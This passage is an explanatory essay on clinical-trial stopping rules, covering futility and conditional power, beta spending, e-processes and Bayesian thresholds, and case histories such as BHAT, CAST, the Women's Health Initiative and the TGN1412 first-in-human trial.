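A stopping boundary needs a defined outcome, but an unexpected reaction can't be defined before it appears. If a committee tests for the reaction in the patients in whom it first noticed it, the test is biased towards finding harm, because the committee noticed the reaction when the numbers were unusual. The committee can define the event at that point and count only later cases, but that exposes more patients to a suspected danger. Alternatively, it can rely on experts' judgement of the first cases, as the PACUTI antibiotic trial does. Two cases of liver failure in healthy volunteers can justify stopping dosing without a statistical test.

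According to the FDA, organisers who want their committee to be free to depart from a rule should acknowledge this in the plan, list the factors that might lead to it, and use statistical methods that remain valid if it happens. ICH gives the example of a trial designed to choose between two doses on efficacy alone. At the interim look, the doses work about equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A sensible committee would drop the higher dose, and the analysis should remain valid if it does.

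The manager of the billing migration is in a similar position. She can set a limit for mismatched balances because she can foresee them, but not for a fault nobody thought of, such as the new system emailing customers about accounts they closed years ago. Someone therefore has to be able to stop the run for a reason that was not listed in advance.

### Conditional power

Futility is easier to put into numbers because the outcome is already defined. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about how well the treatment works in the remaining patients. If θ is the z-score expected at the end of the whole trial under that assumption, and c is the final threshold, then at information fraction t

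conditional power = Φ( [B(t) + θ × (1 − t) − c] / √(1 − t) )

The expression in square brackets is how far above the threshold the final result is expected to be. Dividing it by √(1 − t) measures that distance relative to the noise the remaining patients will add.

Suppose a trial has 1,040 patients, half in each arm. Its planners expect 40% of patients to recover on standard care and want a 90% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%. They allow no early stopping for benefit, so the final threshold is 1.96. With 90% power, θ = 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 if the treatment works as planned. At the halfway look, 104 of 260 patients (40.0%) have recovered on standard care and 112 of 260 (43.1%) on the new treatment.

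1. The gap is 3.1 percentage points and its standard error is 4.3 points, so z = 0.712 and the B-value is √0.5 × 0.712 = 0.503.
2. If the treatment works as designed, the second half should add 3.24/2 = 1.621, for an expected final value of 2.124. Conditional power is Φ((2.124 − 1.96)/0.707), or 59%.
3. If the observed trend continues, the second half should add another 0.503, for an expected final value of 1.007. Conditional power is Φ((1.007 − 1.96)/0.707), or 9%.

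The same data therefore make success either more likely than not or quite unlikely, depending on the assumption. The design assumption ignores the disappointing result so far. The trend assumption treats a noisy estimate as the truth, even though the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +12 points and includes the 10 points the planners hoped for. It also uses the early data twice, once as part of the final result and once to predict the rest.

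Predictive power is a compromise that averages conditional power over all the effects that remain plausible given the data. With no prior opinion about the effect, it is 17% here. PACUTI's futility rule is of this type.

Planners can also convert p-value rules, like those of SHINE, the trial of glucose control after stroke, into conditional power. If a result favouring intensive control is exactly at SHINE's limit after 1,100 patients, conditional power is a little under 5% if the current trend continues. At the limit after 500 patients, it is about 1%. The FDA considers the choice of scale relatively unimportant, provided that planners work out how the design will perform.

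### What a futility rule costs and saves

SHINE's rule avoided enrolling 18% of the planned patients. The loss from stopping early can't be measured in a single trial, because nobody knows what the missing patients would have added, but it can be calculated. The table applies three rules to the 1,040-patient trial, each with one futility look at the halfway point.

| Stop halfway if | Gap that triggers it | Power | Average patients if there is no effect |
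|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 90.0% | 1,040 |
| Conditional power under the design is below 20% | −1.6 points or worse | 89.9% | 853 |
| The new treatment is doing worse than standard care | Below 0 | 89.8% | 780 |
| Conditional power under the trend is below 20% | Below 4.2 points | 85.3% | 607 |

Stopping a trial that is going in the wrong direction reduces the average number of patients by a quarter if the treatment is useless, and barely reduces power. The trend rule reduces the number of patients far more, but it also stops 9% of trials in which the treatment works exactly as planned, and about half of those would have ended with a significant result. The effect of a 20% limit therefore depends heavily on the assumption behind it, so a protocol that gives only the percentage doesn't fully specify its rule.

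The design-based rule is safe because each trial it stops had at least an 80% chance of failing anyway. Among the stopped trials, at most one would have succeeded for every four that would have failed. Since only 10% of trials of a working treatment fail, the rule can lower power by at most 2.5 points, however often the committee looks.

An interim look for benefit reduces the number of patients a trial enrolls if the drug works as planned, while the futility rules above reduce it most when the drug does not work.

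Stopping for futility also has drawbacks that power does not measure. The trial ends with a less precise estimate, less information on side effects and less chance of finding a group of patients who benefit. An effect that takes time to develop may not show up in the early data. The company behind aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, stopped two trials for futility and later argued that the fuller data from one of them showed a benefit.

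### Beta spending

Beta is the chance of a Type II error, so a trial with 90% power has a beta of 10%. A beta-spending function divides this chance among the looks, as an alpha-spending function divides the false positive rate. The statistician calculates the futility limit at each look by assuming that the treatment has the effect the trial was designed to detect.

With an O'Brien-Fleming-type function and a beta of 10%, the trial may spend 2.0% by the halfway point. The limit is therefore the z-score that a trial of a working treatment would fall below only 2% of the time. For the example trial, that limit is about 0.26, or a gap of roughly 1.1 points. The remaining 8% covers trials of a working treatment that reach the end but fall short of a z-score of 1.96. To keep the power at 90%, the planners must raise the maximum size by about 2%, to 1,062 patients. If the treatment does nothing,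 the trial has a 60% chance of stopping halfway and needs about 740 patients on average.

With a beta-spending function, unlike a fixed limit on conditional power, the planners first decide the total loss of power and then derive the limits from it. A late or extra look changes these limits in the same way as it changes an alpha-spending boundary. But the limits still depend on the effect assumed in the design. If the planners assumed a gain of 10 points and a gain of 5 would still matter to patients, the rule will often stop a trial of a treatment whose true gain is 5.

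### Binding and non-binding rules

Stopping for futility prevents some false positives, because a few trials of a useless treatment that start badly would otherwise recover by chance and appear to succeed. Planners can therefore lower the final threshold to recover some of the lost power. If the trend rule in the table is binding, the threshold can fall from 1.96 to about 1.86 while the one-sided false positive rate stays at 2.5%.

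The lower threshold of 1.86 is valid only if the trial stops whenever the rule requires it. If the committee always continued regardless and still used 1.86, the false positive rate would be 3.1%. A non-binding rule keeps the threshold at 1.96, so the false positive rate never exceeds 2.5%, whether the committee follows the rule or overrules it.

The FDA accepts both binding and non-binding futility rules, but if a trial continues after meeting a binding rule for stopping, the agency will probably treat it as having failed to show efficacy, whatever the final result. ICH generally recommends non-binding rules because the decision to stop for futility is usually not mechanical and may depend on safety data or other measures of efficacy. Under a binding rule, a committee that sees an encouraging effect on survival but a poor result on the main outcome must either stop the trial or spoil its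 analysis.

Regulators are stricter about stopping for benefit. The FDA says that a trial should stop for efficacy only if it meets the criteria set in advance. Because stopping early leaves less safety data, the FDA typically reserves such stops for outcomes such as death or irreversible illness, or for results that are highly persuasive in both size and strength of evidence. Some trials, including those of preventive vaccines, may also need a minimum number of patients before any interim analysis. ICH takes much the same position and asks organisers to report both the interim result that stopped the trial and the result that includes all the data that arrived afterwards. The sections on early stopping in both documents cover efficacy and futility but set no numerical limit for harm.

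The FDA's guidance is final, although, like most such guidance, it is a recommendation and not law. ICH's members endorsed E20 as a draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and it does not replace regional guidance until ICH adopts a final version. E20 appears still to be a draft, because the reports of later assemblies describe the adoption of other guidelines. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported that the November assembly adopted a guideline on drug stability. The June 2026 assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice, and E20 was not among the guidelines on which it announced progress (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*).

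### Weighing unlike harms and benefits

All of these calculations measure benefit and harm on one scale, but most treatments change several things at once. Suppose a drug prevents 8 heart attacks and causes 5 major bleeds per 1,000 patients. If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the net benefit is equivalent to preventing 3 heart attacks, but if a bleed is twice as bad, the net harm is equivalent to causing 2. Enrolling more patients would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't settle how to weigh bleeds against heart attacks.

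Organisers can choose weights for the harms and benefits in advance and monitor the total. The Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy, combined several diseases into one index for this purpose. Using a total makes the committee's reasoning visible and harder to adjust to fit the results. It can also hide a serious harm behind a larger number of mild benefits, and weights that suit the average patient may be wrong for someone with a high risk of bleeding. If bleeds prove fatal more often than expected, the committee will have good reason to abandon the original weights.

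## Tests that stay valid however often the data are examined

Group sequential boundaries and spending functions control the false positive rate only if the trial has a fixed planned end, whether in patients, deaths or years. Other tests use limits that stay valid whenever anyone examines the data and however long the trial lasts. Abraham Wald devised the first of these tests in the 1940s.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

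Wald's test compares two precise hypotheses, such as "the treatment does nothing" and "the treatment raises the response rate from 30% to 45%". After each new result, the analyst calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The trial continues while the ratio stays between two limits. For a false positive rate α and a false negative rate β, the upper limit is about (1 − β)/α and the lower limit is about β/(1 − α).

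Peter Armitage brought the method into medicine in the 1950s. In the James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, he describes pairing patients at random, one on each treatment, noting which of the two did better, and plotting the running score on a chart.

With response rates of 30% and 45%, only the patient on the new treatment responds in 0.45 × 0.70 = 31.5% of pairs, and only the control patient responds in 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%. Pairs with matching outcomes don't help to tell the treatments apart. Among the other 48%, the new treatment wins 65.6% of the time if it works as hoped and 50% of the time if it does nothing. So

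- a win multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.656/0.5 = 1.3125
- a loss multiplies it by 0.344/0.5 = 0.6875

For a 2.5% false positive rate and 80% power, the limits are 32 and about 0.21. Thirteen straight wins at the start would end the trial in favour of the new treatment, and five straight losses would end it against the new treatment.

Any sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least 32 times more probable if the treatment works than if it does nothing. Together, those sequences have a probability of about 80% if the treatment works, which is the power, so their probability is at most 80%/32 = 2.5% if it does nothing. This bound holds however many times the data are examined.

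If one of the two hypotheses is exactly true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer patients on average than Wald's sequential test. In this example, Wald's approximations give an average of about 103 pairs if the treatment works and 68 if it does nothing, compared with about 163 patients per arm for a trial with a single final analysis. According to lecture notes from the LTCC, a London graduate programme in mathematics, analysing the data after each group of patients often keeps most of this saving.

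The test has no maximum size, though, so an unlucky trial can go on for a long time. It also doesn't account for effects between zero and 15 points. Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017), in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, question whether a trial should aim to minimise the average number of patients, as this test does.

### A bet against the null hypothesis

E-processes are a more flexible version of the same idea. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, explain them through betting. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each pair of patients, stakes a fraction λ of her current wealth on the new treatment. After n pairs her wealth is

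E_n = (1 + λ₁D₁) × (1 + λ₂D₂) × … × (1 + λₙDₙ)

where D is 1 if the new treatment wins the pair, −1 if it loses and 0 if the outcomes match. If the treatment does nothing, wins and losses are equally likely, whatever the response rate that the two arms share, so every bet is fair. The bettor can change λ from pair to pair as long as she sets it before she sees the outcome.

If the treatment works as hoped, her wealth grows fastest when λ is the share of wins minus the share of losses among the pairs that differ, which here is (0.315 − 0.165)/0.48 = 0.3125. A win then multiplies her wealth by 1.3125 and a loss by 0.6875, the same factors as in Wald's test. This e-process is the likelihood ratio from that test, without the lower limit.

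Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that if the null hypothesis is true

P(E_n ≥ 1/α for any n) ≤ α

For α = 2.5% the limit is 40. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the bettor quits as soon as she has $40 and otherwise plays until the trial ends.
2. No rule for quitting makes fair bets profitable, so her average final wealth is still $1.
3. If p is her chance of reaching $40, those cases alone contribute at least 40p to the average. The other cases cannot subtract from it, because her wealth never falls below zero.
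4. So 40p is at most 1, and p is at most 2.5%.

This bettor checks after every pair. A committee that looks less often can miss some crossings but cannot add any, so its false positive rate is also at most 2.5%. This holds even if the committee schedules another look because the last result was close, or extends the trial beyond its planned size.

The guarantee also holds when someone chooses the stopping time for profit. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) describe a regulator that charges a drug company a fee to run a trial and pays a reward that depends on the results. If the regulator ties the reward to an e-process, a company with a useless drug cannot profit on average, no matter when it stops the trial. For example, the regulator could promise up to 40 times the fee if the e-process reaches 40, because the chance of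 that happening with a useless drug is at most 1 in 40.

### What the flexibility costs

Sokolova and Sokolov measured this drawback in a simulated trial with up to 200 patients per arm and 20 looks at the data, one after every 10 patients per arm. The response rate was 30% on the standard treatment and either 30% or 45% on the new one, and they simulated 50,000 trials for each of the two new-treatment rates. Two of their five rules are Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible response rates, and updates it with the data to give a posterior probability that the new treatment is better.

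| Stop for benefit when | False positives (target 2.5%) | Power | Average patients per arm if the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value is below 0.025 | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
| Posterior probability is above 97.5% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 76 |
| z-score crosses an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-process reaches 40 | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Posterior probability is above about 99.8% | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

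The first two rules do not adjust for repeated looks. They have high power but produce five to six times as many false positives as permitted. Among the three valid rules, the group sequential rule has the most power. In trials where the treatment worked, it found an effect that the e-process missed 14.1% of the time, while the e-process found an effect that it missed 0.2% of the time.

The e-process uses less than half of its error allowance because its wealth usually jumps past 40 instead of landing exactly on it, and because some trials end before chance results would have carried the wealth that far. By a rough calculation, the e-process would need a maximum of about 280 patients per arm, instead of 200, to match the power of the group sequential rule. The calibrated Bayesian rule has the least power, partly because its posterior threshold is the same at every look, which makes it behave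 much like Pocock's boundary.

The gap between the group sequential rule and the e-process depends on the size of the effect. With five looks, it was 2 points when the treatment raised the response rate from 10% to 30%, and 28 points when the increase was from 30% to 40%. Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial of 2,000 patients per arm with the death rates from RECOVERY's test of dexamethasone for Covid-19, 25.7% and 22.9%. The e-process had 31% power, and a single final analysis would have had about 54%.

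*Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) reports larger losses of power. In simulated trials planned for 80% power with one analysis, an e-process had 47.5% to 49.5% power. In trials planned for 90%, it had 63.6% to 64.9%. The false positive rate was between 2.1% and 3.5%, against a limit of 5%.

Power also depends on the size of the bet, λ. In the trial with up to 200 patients per arm, power was 72% with the best λ, 59% with λ = 0.5 and only 12% with λ = 0.1, because wealth grows too slowly with small bets to reach $40 in time. False positives stayed below 2.5% in every case, so a bad guess about the effect reduces power but does not invalidate the error guarantee.

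### Looking after every patient

Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when someone examines the data after every pair of patients. They recalculated the group sequential boundary for each schedule and left the e-process limit at 40.

| Schedule | Power of the e-process | Power of the group sequential rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 equally spaced looks | 68.6% | 87.0% |
| 5 looks at random times | 67.9% | 86.8% |
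| 20 equally spaced looks | 72.3% | 86.1% |
| 200 looks, one after each pair | 75.0% | 10.0% |

The 10.0% power is almost certainly an artefact of the simulation, because the recalculated boundary had a false positive rate of 4.3% in that row when it should have had 2.5%. In theory, the power should also still be about 86%, since O'Brien and Fleming's constant rises only from 2.04 with five looks to 2.24 with unlimited looks.

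The likely cause is the z-score, which divides the gap between the arms by a standard error estimated from each arm's own results. If the first two patients on the new treatment respond and the first two controls do not, that standard error is zero, the z-score is infinite, and the trial stops however high the limit is. If testing starts with the second pair, this happens in 0.3² × 0.7² = 4.4% of trials of a useless treatment and 0.45² × 0.7² = 9.9% of trials of the working one. These figures nearly match the reported 4.3% and 10.0%, so the rule probably never stopped a trial for any other reason.

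So frequent looks alone do not seem to make the e-process better, but it is better when a trial departs from the plan behind its boundary. Suppose a trial reaches its planned 200 patients per arm with a z-score of 1.9, and the organisers find the money for another 100. A group sequential design has already used its whole error allowance, so it has no valid limit for another test, whereas the e-process can continue. The e-process is also exact in small samples, where an approximate z-score can fail as badly as it did here.

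Sokolova and Sokolov recommend group sequential boundaries when the schedule is stable, and e-processes when looks are irregular or the trial may be extended. They also suggest using both, with a boundary for planned looks and an e-process for unplanned looks. If either can stop the trial, the organisers have to divide the 2.5% between them.

### The Bayesian objection

Suppose two teams run identical trials and get identical results, with a final z-score of 2.0. The result is significant for the team that planned a single analysis, but not for the team that planned five analyses with Pocock's boundary. The teams differ only in what they would have done if the earlier results had been different.

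Anscombe (1963) objected to this kind of reasoning in a long review of Armitage's book on sequential trials. He expected the book to do medical research good, but he argued that error rates are the wrong tool for interpreting data and that analysts should follow the likelihood principle. According to that principle, all the evidence in the data about a hypothesis is in the likelihood. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

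posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The decision to stop depends only on results already seen, so it multiplies the likelihood under each hypothesis by the same factor, which cancels in the likelihood ratio.

E-processes are open to the same objection, because the maximum wealth depends on the order in which patients arrive. Sokolova and Sokolov reanalysed a 1965 comparison of four ulcer operations with 100 patients each. Seven patients died after operation A, one after B and one after C. The original order was lost, so they simulated one. The comparison of A with B reached a maximum of 15.3, and the comparison of A with C reached 45.8, above the limit of 40. The bets imply that both comparisons ended at about 12.5, since the death totals were the same. The maxima differed only because B's death came after five of A's deaths, while C's came after all seven.

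### Patients in the trial and patients after it

Anscombe wanted to replace error rates with a count of the people affected. In his model, N patients will receive one of two treatments. Half the patients in the trial get the worse treatment, and when the trial stops, everyone else gets whichever treatment looks better. Stopping late gives the worse treatment to more people in the trial, while stopping early raises the risk of choosing the wrong one for the rest. The best rule minimises the total loss across both groups.

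Jobjörnsson and Christensen give a simple approximation for the early part of a trial when the prior is flat, meaning that it favours no particular effect. The trial should stop when the one-sided p-value falls to about the share of the N patients who have already taken part. With a flat prior, that p-value is also the probability that the treatment that looks better is really the worse one. After 100 patients, the limit is therefore

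- 0.1 for a rare disease with 1,000 patients in all
- 0.01 if there are 10,000
- 0.0001 if there are a million

A fixed standard such as 2.5% would be wrong in this model, because the right amount of evidence depends on how many people will act on the answer. Jobjörnsson and Christensen also consider patients outside the trial who receive the standard treatment while it runs. If these patients greatly outnumber the participants, the limit for adopting the new treatment doubles, because each delay affects more people.

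Under this model, with a million patients in all, a p-value of 0.01 after 100 patients would not be enough to stop the trial. Half of the new participants would keep getting the treatment that looks worse, even though the probability that it is worse would be 99%. Critics often complain that the model gives too little weight to ethics, and Chernoff and Petkau added an ethical cost to it in 1985. The model also assumes that both treatments have the same side effects and that N is known. Doctors rarely know N, though the manager with 2,000 accounts to migrate does. Despite these simplifications, Lai, Levin and colleagues found in *Sequential medical trials* (1980) that three stopping rules for such a model did well by both Bayesian and error-rate standards, and much better than any trial of fixed size.

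### Why a fixed posterior threshold still misleads

In reply to Anscombe, the second row of the simulation table shows that a committee that looks 20 times and stops whenever the posterior probability exceeds 97.5% will recommend 13.5% of useless treatments. The essay *Lucien Le Cam* (2013) repeats Armitage's warning to anyone who does not know that the data came from testing until something succeeded: "Thou shalt be misled".

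Suppose half of all new drugs are useless and the other half raise the response rate from 30% to 45%, and that the prior reflects this. Among the drugs that reach a 97.5% posterior probability of working, at least 97.5% do work, however often the committee looked at the data. Reaching that threshold takes a likelihood ratio of 0.975/0.025 = 39, and by Ville's inequality at most 1 in 39 useless drugs ever reaches it.

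The 13.5% comes from a different prior, which spreads probability smoothly over all response rates and so gives zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal. An analyst who uses this prior assumes that every drug has some effect and asks only about its direction. With this prior, a drug with no effect is certain to cross the threshold if the data are examined enough times. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how seriously to take the possibility that a treatment does nothing, and a committee can't settle that from the trial's own data.

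In January 2026 the American regulator published a draft on these methods, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is non-binding and mainly concerns a trial's final conclusions, although it notes that Bayesian calculations can also govern interim analyses. Sokolova and Sokolov describe its three ways to define success:

- **Calibration.** The organisers simulate the trial and raise the posterior threshold until the false positive rate is 2.5%. That is how the 97.5% in the table became 99.8%, and they would have to repeat the simulation if the schedule changed.
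- **Direct interpretation.** The organisers and the FDA agree that the prior accurately summarises current belief, and the posterior probability then justifies the decision without any calibration.
- **Weighing the consequences.** The threshold depends on the harm of approving a useless drug compared with the harm of rejecting a good one, which is close to Anscombe's approach.

The draft does not mention e-processes. A post on a statistics blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), called it discouraging that calibration came first. But FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* says that the usual error-rate criterion may not suit Bayesian trials, for example when they borrow information from earlier ones. The draft describes one such trial, of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection. The trial's main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial, and the FDA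 approved Rebyota in 2022.

If a trial's organisers only want the freedom to look often, calibration is the easiest of the three to defend, though it requires a stricter threshold when looks are added, much as a group sequential boundary does. Direct interpretation would remove that requirement, but the organisers would first have to convince the FDA that their prior is accurate.

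## Six trials in which a stopping rule was tested

The error rates of stopping boundaries and futility rules hold only under their assumptions. In a real trial, reports arrive late, treatments act unexpectedly, and a committee has to decide whether to follow the rule. Six well-known trials show where such planning worked and where it failed.

### Propranolol after a heart attack

In the late 1970s doctors did not know whether beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, save lives after a heart attack. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT) gave propranolol, a beta-blocker, or a placebo to 3,837 people who had had a heart attack 5 to 21 days earlier. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, by Friedman, DeMets and Hardy, is an insiders' account of the monitoring. The planners expected 18% of the placebo group to die within three years and hoped that propranolol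 would reduce this to about 13%. The data monitoring committee planned to meet every six months from May 1979 until June 1982. It chose O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, then very new, partly because it requires stronger evidence to stop early in a trial than later.

The choice mattered as early as October 1979, when the z-score for deaths passed 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's limit for the second of seven looks is 3.86, so the committee continued the trial.

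By April 1981 the z-score was 2.34 and the limit had fallen to 2.44. That month a trial of timolol, another beta-blocker, reported a fall in deaths from 16.2% to 10.4% among 1,884 heart attack survivors. The committee still recommended continuing BHAT. Earlier beta-blocker trials had given conflicting results, and BHAT's result had not crossed the limit. All of BHAT's patients were at least six months past their heart attack, and nobody had evidence that starting a beta-blocker so late would help, so the placebo group was not missing a proven treatment.

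In October 1981 the z-score was 2.82 against a limit of 2.23, and the committee debated whether to stop. It calculated conditional power and found that the result would very probably stay significant even if propranolol did nothing for the remaining nine months. Those months would add almost nothing to the estimates for the first two years. The consent form also promised patients that the study would stop as soon as anyone knew that propranolol helped. The arguments for continuing were that doctors would keep patients on the drug for years, while very few participants had reached their fourth year, and that some doctors might find a shortened trial less convincing. The committee recommended stopping in a closely divided vote, and the sponsor, the American National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), agreed. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the propranolol group and 9.8% of the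 placebo group had died, a difference of about 50 deaths.

Researchers are still studying how long patients should take beta-blockers. ReachMD describes a South Korean trial, SMART-DECISION, which randomised 2,540 long-term users to stop or continue. Of those who stopped, 58 of 1,246 died, had another heart attack or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 74 of 1,294 who continued. These results don't show that the BHAT committee was wrong, because the treatment of heart attacks has changed greatly since 1981. The committee would also have learned only a little about the fourth year from nine more months of the trial.

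### Drugs that suppressed the warning sign

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and planned for 4,400 patients and about 425 sudden deaths. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80% on one of the drugs during a preliminary period.

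The investigators were so confident of a benefit that they proposed a one-sided test at the 5% level. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recall that the committee tightened this to 2.5% and added an equally strict limit for harm. The committee called the harm limit advisory and did not expect to need it.

The committee first saw outcomes in September 1988, at an information fraction of 5%, and knew the arms only as X and Y. The table combines figures from DeMets and Friedman and from the University of Washington slides. The two values marked "about" were calculated with the same formulas.

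| Data | Sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, placebo | Same, active drugs | z-score | Limit for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as reported | 3 | 19 | −3.43 | −3.22 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | 10 | 22 | about −2.1 | about −3.1 |
| April 1989 | 13 | 35 | −3.22 | −2.97 |

The results were beyond the limit for harm, but the committee decided that 22 events were too few to act on, whichever arm was the placebo. Ten more events had already happened that clinics had not yet reported, seven of them on placebo. If the committee had obeyed the limit, it would have stopped the trial and then seen the evidence weaken as those reports arrived. But continuing the trial also exposed patients to harm, and by April another 13 on the active drugs had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 on placebo.

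The centre managing the data summarised it every month, and in January 1989 it warned the NHLBI that the gap was widening. On 2 March the committee learned in a conference call that the drugs were doing worse. It asked staff to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. In April, with the result confirmed and only about 15% of the expected events recorded, it recommended ending treatment with encainide and flecainide. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on either drug and 26 of 743 on placebo had died or had a cardiac arrest from any cause.

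There had been too few events to judge moricizine, and they slightly favoured the drug, so the committee let that comparison continue as CAST-II. In the original trial all patients took active drugs during the preliminary period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in those weeks. The committee had the investigators fix this, and CAST-II compared moricizine with placebo from the first day. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine during the first two weeks of treatment, and 3 on placebo. The main comparison had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, and the committee recommended stopping.

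The look at 5% of the information gave the first sign that something was wrong. DeMets and Friedman point out that the trial would have harmed more patients if the first look had come at 25% or 50% of the expected events.

### Hormones with effects in both directions

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested whether hormone therapy prevents disease in women after menopause. One of its trials gave 16,608 women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, describe how the trial's statisticians prepared for mixed results by inventing scenarios in which some diseases became rarer and others more common, and asking each committee member whether they would stop the trial.

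The final plan had 15 interim looks, one every six months, with O'Brien–Fleming limits. The committee would consider stopping for benefit only if coronary heart disease crossed its limit and the global index, which counted each woman's first serious event, also showed a benefit. The committee would consider stopping for harm if any single disease crossed its limit and the z-score of the index was below −1.0. The limit for breast cancer, the main safety concern, was easier to cross than those for other harms.

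The planners also assumed that hormones take years to act, so an early difference between the arms would probably be chance. Their test therefore gave early events little weight, and increased the weight over three years for heart disease and ten for cancer. In 1998 a separate trial in women with heart disease reported extra heart attacks in the first year of treatment. The WHI data were showing a similar pattern, but the weighted test was insensitive to it. The committee also asked to see unweighted results, and in 2000 and 2001 it had participants informed of the early risks, although no single disease had crossed its limit.

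The tenth analysis covered data up to 28 February 2002. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event on hormones divided by the rate on placebo.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | 1.41 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 66 | 31 | 1.99 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 160 | 116 | 1.28 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 0.61 |
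| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 0.64 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | 1.14 |
| Deaths from any cause | 214 | 203 | 0.98 |

The weighted z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, past its limit of −2.32, and the score for the global index was −1.62. The next meeting was eight weeks away, so the statisticians repeated the analysis before it with two more months of data. The breast cancer score was then −2.92, still past its limit. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping, and the results came out in July. The index figures correspond to about 19 more women per 10,000 having a serious event per year of treatment.

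Breast cancer crossed its limit only in the weighted test. Without the weights, it was at −2.05. Pulmonary embolism was at −3.23 without the weights, just short of its stricter limit of −3.25, and at only −2.17 with them. The weights made the early harm to the heart and lungs count for less and the later rise in breast cancer count for more.

The Women's Health Initiative (2025) told the FDA in comments that, with data from the complete treatment period, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant but the increase in breast cancer was. After 20 years, the increase in breast cancer was 28%. The effect on medical practice went beyond the trial's question. Hormone use among American women in this age range fell from 29.5% in 2001–2002 to 4.7% in 2017–2020. Many younger women who had taken hormones for hot flushes stopped too, although the investigators had said in 2002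 that short-term use for symptoms could be reasonable. The argument continued in December 2025, when Jacques Rossouw, an investigator on the original trials, wrote a commentary in the Women's Health Initiative's *News from the WHI Study* (2025). He objected to an article by Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, and colleagues, which he thought gave small observational studies too much credit.

A parallel trial tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. By its thirteenth look, the z-score for stroke was −2.54, short of the limit of −2.79, and 623 women in each arm had had an event on the global index. No single disease had crossed its limit. The committee could not agree on whether to continue, and in February 2004, after a separate review, the NHLBI ended the trial because of the strokes and the lack of any benefit to the heart. Later follow-up showed a significant reduction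 in breast cancer, which had been only a trend when the trial ended.

### Dosing volunteers minutes apart

Early safety trials have too few participants for a statistical boundary, so the main protection is the time between one person's dose and the next. In March 2006, staff at a private research unit in a London hospital gave people TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells, for the first time. They infused six healthy men with the drug and two with placebo, starting each infusion about ten minutes after the last. *Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial of the anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six men given the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of their dose and were critically ill within 16 hours. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for more than a week.

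The British regulator had approved the trial. The protocol spaced out the doses, but only over a short period, and the regulator estimated that 80% of first-phase trials had no spacing at all because their starting doses were so low. The dose in this trial was about 500 times lower than one that monkeys had tolerated, but later laboratory work showed that it was close to the dose that stimulates human immune cells the most. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, lists as one lesson that the developers should have been more cautious after the monkeys released small amounts of inflammatory proteins.

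If harm takes a time D to appear and staff dose a new person at every interval I, the number of people who will have received the drug when the first one falls ill is about

1 + D/I

rounded down, up to the size of the group. With a delay of 90 minutes and an interval of 10, that is ten people, more than the whole group. With an interval of a day, it is one.

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, it recommended that in trials of this type one person should receive the first dose, with enough time for reactions to develop before anyone else does. The European Medicines Agency published a guideline in 2007 and revised it in 2017. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* explains two practices in the revision:

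- **Sentinel dosing:** one person in the first group receives a single dose before the others.
- **Staggering:** a set period of observation separates each person, or small group, from the next.

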